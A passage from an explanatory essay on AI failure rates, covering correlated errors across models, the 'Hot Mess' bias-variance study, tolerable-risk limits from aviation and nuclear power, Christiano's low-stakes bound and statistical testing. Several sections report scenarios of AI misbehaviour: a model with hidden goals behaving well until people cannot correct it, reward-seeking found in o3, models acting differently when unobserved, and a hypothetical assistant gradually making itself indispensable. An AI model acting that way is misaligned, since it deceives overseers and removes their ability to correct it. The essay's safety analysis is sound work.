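Christiano's remedy is to direct reviewers' attention to the decisions most likely to be surprising. This could be simple for the file assistant. Reviewing 1% of its million daily tasks takes 10,000 reviews. If deletions make up 1% of tasks, the same reviewers could check every deletion and catch the fixed error the first time it occurs.

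### Copies that fail together

Companies usually run many copies of one model. The copies have identical parameters, so a given request has the same chance of causing a violation in each. Their random draws differ, so chance errors occur in different copies at different times. A systematic error occurs in every copy that encounters the condition that triggers it, and one software update can create that condition on thousands of computers in a morning.

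For the same reason, copies are poor at checking each other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ are wrong together:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. If each model errs once in 1,000 cases, both fail on the same case once in a million when their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and once in 1,000 when they share every error (ρ = 1). Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 for models' written answers, and at that value both models fail together about once in 4,000 cases.

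A majority vote among copies has the same weakness. If three copies each err independently in 1% of runs on a request, the majority is wrong in only 0.03% of votes. But if each errs in 60% of runs, the majority is wrong in 65% of votes, so voting makes a systematic error more frequent.

Using models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors in one study. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one of their two methods, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false statements, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With the other method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

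Unrelated models sometimes make nearly identical mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, and on some of these they all chose the same one of nine wrong answers. Mistakes in the answer key could partly explain this.

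### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

*The Hot Mess of AI* measures how much of a model's error is consistent. Hägele and colleagues gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same error and 1 if its errors show no consistent direction.

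Suppose a system can only keep or break a rule, and it breaks the rule in a share r of runs on one request. If a violation counts as 1 and correct behaviour as 0, the average squared error is r, the squared bias is r², and the variance is r − r². Dividing the variance by the average squared error gives an error-incoherence of 1 − r. This is 0 for the folder name that always causes a deletion and 0.999999 for the evenly spread errors, even though the two assistants have the same overall failure rate.

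The study tested models on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, 500 programming tasks, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. It mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Variance made up a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

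Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. Averaging is hard to apply to actions, because an assistant cannot repeat an action such as deleting a folder and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Several critics dispute this. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of error due to variance does not show how large the error is or what a capable system might do. A system with almost no bias and only slightly more variance is highly "incoherent" by this measure but still very effective. RobertM also notes that the results on model size were mixed.

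Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that inconsistent errors are still preferable because they make unwanted behaviour less likely to point in the same direction across runs. He defended the finding on task length but apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team revised. The revised post states that the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent.

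Even the finding on task length has another possible explanation. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one. The scatter in answers would then come from the questions rather than the models.

RobertM also complains that the study assumes models don't hide their goals. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a model with a hidden goal would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. That is true only if the test includes the conditions under which the model acts on its goal. Hägele and colleagues say that their method, which needs tasks with known right answers, can reveal little about hidden objectives.

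The measure can also make a learned tendency look like noise. The fishing-trip question, with 8.7% harmful answers, has an error-incoherence of 91% by the formula for a single request, even though the tendency to give them came from the poisoned recipes. And 30 runs are too few to find rare violations. If a violation occurs in one run in 1,000, there is a 97% chance that it appears in none of the 30.

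### Tracing a violation to its cause

Suppose the assistant has wrongly deleted a folder and its developers want to know why. They can restore the user's files in a sandbox and run the same request 100 times. If violations were spread evenly across requests, each run would have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, so even a single recurrence strongly suggests that something about this request makes failure more likely.

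If all 100 runs go well, the request probably doesn't trigger the error every time, but it may still trigger it occasionally. A request that fails 3% of the time passes 100 runs in a row about 5% of the time. The sandbox may also lack the faulty connection that caused the deletion, or look enough like a test to change the model's behavior. A rare failure can also look systematic if the model always picks its most probable word, because it will repeat the error on every run, even if changing a comma would have prevented it.

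The next step is to reword the request without changing its meaning. If every version fails, the error probably depends on the task itself. If only the original fails, it probably depends on the wording. Wording can have a large effect, and Hägele and colleagues cite a study in which changes that preserved the meaning lowered models' accuracy by up to 12%. But rewording can also remove the trigger by accident. A tester who replaces "fishing trip" with "weekend away" could wrongly conclude that the harmful answer was a fluke.

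Developers can also ask opposite questions, such as whether the assistant may delete the folder and whether it must keep it. If the assistant answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong, so developers can detect the error without knowing the correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to find errors that two models share. After they corrected for the models' general tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset. It missed the rest because the models' answers were consistent but wrong.

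Changing the context can show why the rule failed. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes repeating the relevant information just before the risky action, then giving the model an explicit way to ask for more information. If the repetition stops the violation, the rule had probably lost its influence during a long task. If the violation stops only when the model can ask, the model had failed to check something it could have found out. Violations that persist after both changes suggest that the model learned to prefer the wrong action. The post reports no experiments. A reminder may also signal that somebody is checking the rule, and a reward-seeking model would then improve because it expects to be checked. Replaying tasks from ordinary use gives fewer such signals.

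When several violations are on record, developers can look for what the violations have in common. Suppose 15 of 20 wrongful deletions happened when the assistant had full access to the computer and no sandbox, and only 2% of all tasks run that way. Chance alone would put fewer than one of the 20 in that group. With only a few violations, developers can easily find meaningless patterns. The chance that three violations all share a particular feature found in 10% of tasks is one in 1,000, but developers who examine 1,000 such features should expect to find about one match by coincidence. They need to test the suspected condition on new tasks. A long tail of failures may show no common feature, and the record leaves out violations that nobody noticed.

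Finally, developers can retrain the model from a different random starting point and run the failed request on both versions. If both fail, the cause probably lies in the data, the scoring or the request itself, and further training of the same kind is unlikely to help. If only one fails, the error may come from an accident of that training run. Hägele and colleagues note that such accidents are common, citing a finding that models with equal accuracy can disagree on 70% of individual predictions when only the random starting point differs. An error of this kind is still systematic for users, because every copy of the released version has it.

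## Deciding which mistakes can be afforded

Developers who know why their assistant deleted a folder still have to decide how many more such deletions they can accept. The usual starting point is expected loss:

expected loss = number of uses × failure rate × average harm per violation

With 30 days of backups, users can undo each of the assistant's violations in ten minutes. At 365 violations a year, that takes about 61 hours and, at $30 an hour, costs them about $1,800. The company might reasonably decide that another round of training isn't worth the money.

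But suppose 2% of users look for the folder only after the 30 days are over, and losing it for good costs $10,000 on average. About seven permanent losses a year would then cost $73,000, or 98% of the total. Halving the failure rate would reduce the total from about $75,000 to $37,000. Keeping backups for longer, so that only 0.5% of users look too late, would reduce it to $20,000, even if the model failed just as often.

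### Where averages stop helping

Expected loss is a good measure when losses are small and numerous, because gains elsewhere can make up for them, but a poor one when a single loss is permanent and large enough to end the activity. Suppose a company lets an assistant manage the only copy of its records. Each year the assistant has a 1% chance of destroying the records and ruining the company, and otherwise it raises the company's value by 50%. The expected value grows by 48.5% a year (0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485), so by that measure the company should keep using the assistant forever. Yet the company's chance of surviving 100 years is 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 years is below 1%.

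An investor who owns thousands of such companies can rely on the average, because the survivors' gains cover the losses from the ruined ones. A single company can't rely on the average, and nor can humanity, because neither has others whose gains could offset its ruin.

False confidence is especially dangerous when the harm is permanent. An assistant that is wrongly certain a backup exists deletes the file, when it could have asked first if it had been unsure. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Bengio lists confidently wrong predictions about the harm an action could do among the things people can't risk from a superintelligent AI.

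### Tolerable rates in aviation and nuclear power

Safety engineers avoid relying on a single average by setting a separate limit for each level of harm. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator gives these limits for failures of airliner systems:

| Severity | Typical effect on people | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
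| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that system failures should cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard would have been impractical, so they assumed that an airliner has at most 100 ways of failing catastrophically and gave each an equal share of that limit.

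The limit therefore applies to each way of failing, not to the whole aircraft, and it depends on how many ways of failing are assumed. If an assistant had 10,000 separate ways of causing a catastrophe, the probability of each would have to stay below one in 100 billion to give the same total.

Even a calculated probability below one in a billion doesn't satisfy the FAA if experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, the FAA also requires that no single failure can lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. For the file assistant, the equivalent rule would be that no single wrong decision by the model can destroy the only copy of a file. Developers can follow this rule without knowing the failure rate, for example by keeping backups that the assistant cannot delete.

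*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that British nuclear regulators set two limits on the risk of death per year of running a plant. They consider a risk above one in 10,000 unacceptable and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. For risks between such limits, safety engineers commonly apply the principle that operators must reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. European transport regulators have instead required new systems to be no riskier than the best existing ones.

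### What developers use for AI

Companies that build the most capable AI models mostly set capability thresholds instead of tolerable rates of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help make a biological weapon, at which the company has to add safeguards or stop. Ziosi and colleagues point out that an ability shows that a harm is possible but not how likely it is, because the likelihood also depends on who has access to the model and what they want to do with it.

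The thresholds are often vague as well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in creating biological weapons, a phrase that identifies a real concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of only 10% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers. The developer counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

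Numerical limits alone would not solve the problem. Estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe rest on debatable assumptions and may span a very wide range, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If the estimates run from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million, a limit of one in 100,000 falls within that range and doesn't settle whether to release the model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore requires a safety margin to allow for tests that miss abilities, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that users get around.

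Some companies compare a new model with models already on the market and accept it if it adds little risk, but small increases can compound. If each release is 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point, even though each increase looked harmless.

Another proposal is the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For AI, the claim might be that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a stated limit for as long as the model is on the market. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that the people who approve a system may not understand the argument, particularly if AI wrote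 parts of it. They want decision-makers to pass tests on the safety case and to list what they don't understand. They applied the method to a fictional robot maker that uses an AI coding agent, but haven't yet given the tests to anyone.

People also disagree about who should set the limits. In aviation, the regulator decides how often catastrophic failures may happen. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that AI developers choose the risk categories, set the thresholds and judge their own safeguards, so those whose conduct is in question decide which risks society should tolerate.

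### Decisions that are cheap one at a time

Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Nobody needs to prevent every mistake in such a situation. The file assistant's situation is low-stakes as long as users can restore whatever it deletes.

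The formal version describes an AI that makes T decisions in a row, using three quantities:

- U(t, y) is the expected utility, or value of the overall outcome, if the AI gives output y at decision t and an aligned system (one that does what people want) makes all later decisions.
- ρ (rho) is the most that the choice of output at any one decision can change this utility.
- k is the retraining delay. Developers can train the AI on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k.

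Christiano aims to keep the AI's regret, measured against an aligned system, to at most a constant multiple of ρk√T. Here ρk is roughly the damage the AI can do before retraining takes effect. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per decision approaches zero as the AI keeps working.

With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring the constant, the bound for a million decisions is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. For a hundred million decisions, it is 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000, or 0.01 per decision. The permitted total grows tenfold even as the average falls to a tenth, so the bound does not guarantee that mistakes ever stop.

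### How the proof works

Christiano gives the argument for k = 1 and expects longer delays to change little. It begins by splitting the total loss into one part for each decision. Let V(t) be the expected utility if the AI makes the first t decisions and an aligned system makes the rest. V(0) is then the result of aligned decisions throughout, and V(T) is what the AI actually achieves. The total loss is

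V(0) − V(T) = (V(0) − V(1)) + (V(1) − V(2)) + … + (V(T−1) − V(T))

All the values in between cancel. If V falls from 100 to 98, stays at 98, and then falls to 95, the three decisions reduce V by 2, 0 and 3, for a total loss of 5. Each difference compares two outcomes that differ only in who makes decision t, so it equals the gap in U(t, y) between the aligned system's output and the AI's, which can't exceed ρ.

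This means that a training program can work on one decision at a time. After each decision it moves the AI's parameters a small step, of size η, in the direction that reduces the loss on that decision. Let D be the distance between the AI's starting parameters and those of the aligned system, and let G be the steepest slope of the loss. A standard result in the theory of online learning gives

total loss ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

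Smaller steps increase D²/(2η) because they take longer to reach the good parameters, while larger steps increase ηG²T/2 because they overshoot more on every decision. Setting η = D/(G√T) makes the two terms equal and gives a total of DG√T. The slope G grows in proportion to ρ, so the loss is of order ρ√T.

The proof doesn't assume that future decisions resemble past ones. After a distribution shift the AI may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new data corrects it, and in a low-stakes setting people can tolerate the mistakes it makes in the meantime.

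It does assume that the loss is convex, or shaped like a bowl, so that a small enough step downhill from any point brings the parameters closer to the best ones. But a neural network's loss has many valleys, and training can end up in a poor one. Christiano answers that this handicaps aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best system training can find. He describes this part as heuristic and says he would change his mind if experiments contradicted it.

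The other large assumption is a perfect objective, meaning that the training program knows U(t, y) exactly, including consequences that may take years to appear. If it scores the file assistant on how satisfied users are the same evening, it won't count the harm of deleting tax records that somebody needs three years later. The assistant could then have very low regret by its training score and still be deleting the wrong files. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute the true utilities and settles for the weaker goal of an AI that does as well as an aligned system in expectation, given what people know at the time.

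Even under these assumptions, the bound is of little use for the file assistant. If its developers retrain it once a day, k is a million. The bound per decision, ρk/√T, then takes a million days to fall below ρ, which is already the largest possible loss on one decision. If losses are convex, a better bound comes from having k separate learners take turns, so that each gets its feedback before its next decision. Each learner's bound is about ρ√(T/k), for a total of about ρ√(kT), or 0.1ρ per decision after 100 days. But reducing the bound to one millionth of ρ per decision would still take a trillion days. The theorem gives a reason to expect steady improvement, but it doesn't provide a failure rate that a developer could promise to customers.

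### Harm in small steps

Christiano warns that a low-stakes world can still be dangerous. He imagines a society with so many safeguards that any big change happens in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what an AI is doing, things can get worse step by step without any single decision that would have alarmed them.

The file assistant could do this without deleting anything. Suppose it moves a few documents a day into a filing system that only it can navigate. Users can reverse each move, but after three years the company can't find its own contracts without the assistant. A perfect objective would have penalized each move for its share of the eventual harm. Reviewers who look at one move at a time see nothing wrong, so the low-stakes condition doesn't help unless somebody can also judge where the moves lead.

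*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how a safety case for an AI research agent might use the low-stakes idea. One of its main claims is that the agent only needs to answer correctly most of the time to be safe. The agent could do harm through its papers or by producing malicious code, but the sketch works out the argument only for papers. A few bad papers among many sound ones need not ruin a research programme, whereas a single piece of malicious code might do permanent damage.

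Estimating how many real situations are high-stakes takes judgement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers it fairly implausible that an AI's honest mistake would by itself cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering usually catches such mistakes. It names two exceptions. An AI doing research might invent something dangerous without realising it, and competition might push armies to use AI despite the risks.

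### The argument that there is no second attempt

Christiano leaves catastrophes, where even one bad decision is too many, to a separate model. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, think catastrophes are the central problem. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that the first failure of a sufficiently capable AI would leave nobody able to try again.

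Dung and Mai's argument depends on an AI that is capable enough to stop people from correcting it and has goals that conflict with human survival. It also depends on a gap between testing and use. Developers can safely study only systems that people could still overpower, so no earlier test could reproduce the situation of the first system that people can't overpower. This change is a distribution shift, and the AI might recognise it. They describe how a system could behave well so that people release it or make it more capable, and then cause catastrophic harm once nobody can prevent it.

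Defenders of gradual deployment reply that developers can make the gap small. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, recommends giving the technology early and frequent contact with reality to expose wrong predictions. Developers could release successive versions from the same training run, each only slightly better than the last, instead of occasional large jumps. This works if dangerous tendencies first appear in a mild form, somebody notices them, and developers fix the cause.

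LeCun goes further. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls it ridiculous to think that getting AI slightly wrong would kill everyone. He compares AI to airliners, arguing that jet engines became safe through gradual refinement rather than a general principle, and that a better engine was also a safer one. He expects AI to progress in stages from the intelligence of a cat or a parrot to that of a human, with better guardrails at each stage, and he expects well-behaved AIs to stop any that go rogue. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reproduces a statement in which he compares worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about jet engines in 1920, and says that small errors may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but won't wipe out humanity.

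The comparison is weakest for the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe. When a jet engine failed, the engineers were still alive, had the wreckage, and could ground the other aircraft. Aviation also doesn't rely on iteration alone. Before an airliner enters service, the FAA expects the manufacturer to show that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the whole life of the fleet.

The argument doesn't depend on the belief, which LeCun also attributes to his opponents, that superintelligence will arrive suddenly, when somebody discovers a secret and switches on a machine. Even if abilities grow smoothly, there will be a first system that people can no longer correct. Gradual progress does help, because the system just before that one will be very similar and may already show the same fault. It helps less if a system hides the fault until it can get away with it.

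Much depends on how often new dangerous tendencies appear in a mild form first, which gives developers a warning. Suppose nine in ten do, and developers always fix those. If ten new dangerous tendencies arise on the way to very capable AI, the chance that at least one arrives without warning is 65%. If 999 in 1,000 give a warning, the chance is 1%. Nobody has measured this share. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 found reward-seeking in a model that people could still correct, which is the kind of early warning gradualists expect, but the researchers needed a specially designed test to see it.

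LeCun's hope that good AIs will restrain bad ones has a similar weakness. Good AIs trained with the same methods as the bad ones may share the same faults, just as copies of a model tend to fail together.

People also disagree about whether companies would act on a warning. In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, LeCun said that, at worst, engineers will find no good way to make such systems safe and won't deploy them. One commenter on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* said the real disagreement was about how much warning people will get and how reliably a company like Meta, where LeCun then worked, would stop. The commenter thought the amount of warning was the better subject for technical experts to discuss, since few people outside the field share LeCun's confidence that companies would stop.

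In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the AI company Mechanize also criticizes how Yudkowsky and Soares argue, complaining that their book relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute. That is a fair complaint about the presentation, but the individual premises can be tested to some extent, for instance by checking whether models behave differently when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching. Barrett and colleagues used the book's argument as a stress test of their method. They concluded that when uncertainty is very high, a decision may have to rest on theoretical arguments instead of measurements, and that those arguments still need a basis in fact.

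The no-second-attempt argument applies much more strongly to systematic failures than to rare ones. A system with a stable tendency to resist correction will do so whenever it can. A rare slip that doesn't reflect any such tendency would have to be catastrophic on its own to rule out a second attempt, and the usual precautions, such as backups and second approvals, have a good chance of catching it.

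### Safety measures that only postpone a failure

If a catastrophic failure is bound to happen eventually, delaying it may not be an improvement. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, that some safety measures could then do more harm than good. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall from four feet would break a few bones, but a higher fall may kill her.

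For AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, since neither makes the instruments or the burglars more dangerous over time. A safeguard on the file assistant could make its accidents more dangerous. If it prevents early accidents with holiday photos, a hospital may come to trust the assistant with patient records, and the first serious accident will happen there.

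Suppose a failure does one unit of damage for each year AI has been growing more powerful. With a 20% chance of failure each year, the first failure comes after five years on average and does five units of damage. If safety measures cut the chance to 10% a year, the first failure comes after ten years on average and does twice as much damage.

Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain. If safety measures halve the yearly chance of failure each year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the failure has an 81% chance of never happening, and the expected damage drops from five units to about 0.36. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. If the yearly chance can't fall below 1%, failure is certain in the long run, and the expected damage rises to about 86 units. They add that safety requires precision that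 destruction doesn't, and that even if safety and danger grow at the same pace, danger will sometimes exceed safety by chance.

Both sets of numbers are possible, so the claim that failure is certain needs more evidence than the observation that people make mistakes. The figure of 86 also depends on the assumption that AI will keep growing more powerful for decades while nobody stops it, and it excludes any good AI does in that time.

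Another reply is to limit the damage a failure does. Backups, for example, limit the damage from a deletion no matter how late it happens. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind but doubt that they would work against a very powerful AI, because some harm, such as death, is irreversible. They do allow for an exception in the climbing analogy. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, so she would fall farther, but she might still be better off because she could use them to slow her fall.

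Another objection is that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. If it is saved, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total falls from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that saving the village is right. They doubt that AI resembles this case, because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen, and an early one might lead people to prevent them. They note that a superintelligent AI might ignore humanity, but that possibility also weakens their own premise that a failure is certain.

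The argument about early disasters supports gradual deployment, whose defenders also want failures to happen while they are still small. It counts against safety measures that hide a fault without removing it, but not against those that record small failures and correct their causes.

Readers in an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues raised two further objections to the claim that safety measures make an eventual failure worse by letting AI become more powerful first. One is that pausing AI development, the main safety measure Yudkowsky proposes, stops AI from becoming more powerful. The other is that developers seem to be rushing ahead without any promising way to make AI safe, in which case withholding safety measures wouldn't hold them back.

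The argument also depends on damage continuing to grow. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that once a fall is high enough to kill, extra height makes it no worse, though they add that an AI could do worse things than kill everyone. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first failure of a very capable AI would cause extinction, postponing that failure from one such system to a later one adds little harm and gives everyone more years to live.

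## Measuring the failure rate by testing ordinary use

Once developers have chosen a tolerable failure rate, they have to find out whether their assistant meets it. The most direct way is to give it ordinary tasks in a sandbox and count the violations. But a good assistant may produce none during the test, and that doesn't mean its failure rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant completes N independent tasks without a violation. If its failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks as p grows. It falls to 5% when

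(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

By the rule of three, developers who see no failures in N tasks can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/N. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they need 3 million tasks without a failure, or three days of the assistant's normal work. To show that it is below one in a billion, they need 3 billion, or more than eight years of work.

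The 95% means that an assistant with a failure rate of 3/N or higher would fail the test at least 95% of the time. Raising the confidence level to 99% only changes the 3 to 4.6.

Assistants that are safer than claimed often fail the test too. An assistant that commits one violation per 2 million tasks, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million tasks without a violation. At one per 10 million the chance is 74%, so developers need an assistant with about a tenth of the claimed failure rate to have a good chance of proving their claim.

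### After the first violation

If one violation turns up in 3 million tasks, the test no longer supports the claim, because the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/N to 4.7/N, or about 1.6 in a million. This is true even though the observed rate, one in 3 million, is below the claimed rate.

| Violations in the test | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Tasks needed to support one in a million |
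|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8/N | 7.8 million |

Developers will usually want to fix a fault they find, but the fixed assistant is a new system. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn that a bad fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

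Repeated fixing also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

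### Tasks that are not independent

The rule of three can be badly wrong when failures come in clusters. An assistant that wipes a thousand folders on one day in a thousand averages one violation a day, yet it has a 99.7% chance of showing no violations in a three-day test with 3 million tasks. The relevant sample size is the number of days, and the developers would need about 3,000 days without a violation to support a claim that such days are rarer than one in a thousand.

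Repeating the same requests has a similar effect. If the developers run 3,000 requests 1,000 times each, they have 3 million results but only 3,000 different requests. If they find no violations, the test supports the claim that fewer than one request in 1,000 reliably triggers a violation, which is much weaker than a claim of fewer than one in a million.

The system must also stay the same throughout the test. If the developers update the model halfway through, the new version has completed only 1.5 million tasks, enough to support a rate of one in 500,000. The same problem arises if the model stays fixed but a new backup program changes the files the model works on.

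### Why one in a billion was out of reach

Engineers met these limits long before language models, when they began to put software in charge of aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period without failures allows someone to expect if they start out knowing nothing about the software's failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

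t₀/(t₀ + t)

So the software has an even chance of running for as long again without a failure. After three days without a failure, the file assistant would have a 0.8% chance of going a year without one. It would need 99 years without a failure to have a 99% chance of getting through the next year without one.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the software can be more optimistic, but a developer's track record is weaker evidence than one might hope. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, the same kind of reasoning puts the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%.

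Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

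Regulators responded by not requiring proof of such high reliability. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines let operators assume at best one failure per 10,000 demands from safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. The guidance for airliner software prescribed good engineering practice instead of a numerical failure rate, because no available method could establish such a rate with enough confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that a later industrial standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

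Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that testers can run quickly. A system that receives one input a month, but takes a computer only a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only 16 days of testing. The file assistant is an intermediate case. If each task takes a minute, 10,000 sandboxed copies could finish 3 billion tasks in about seven months. At one cent a task, this would cost $30 million, and the developers would still need 3 billion realistic tasks and a reliable way to judge the results.

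### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula behind the rule of three to driverless cars. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when the paper was published. If deaths did occur, measuring their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

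*With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. That is roughly what happened. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. This is a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With three crashes, the upper limit on the crash rate is 7.8/N, or one per 35 million miles. The human benchmark is about one per 5 million miles, so even the upper limit is about one-seventh of the human rate.

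Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and the record is less conclusive for deaths alone. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, and one death would raise the requirement to 435 million. The cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), whereas the national death rate covers every kind of road. The total spans several years of driving, so if Waymo changed the software in that time, no single version has driven that many miles.

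### Replaying old conversations

Waymo gathered this evidence by carrying passengers, which means that it came after the decision to put the cars on the road. OpenAI has tried to get similar evidence about its language models before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how this works:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users.
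2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then count how often each known kind occurs.
4. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

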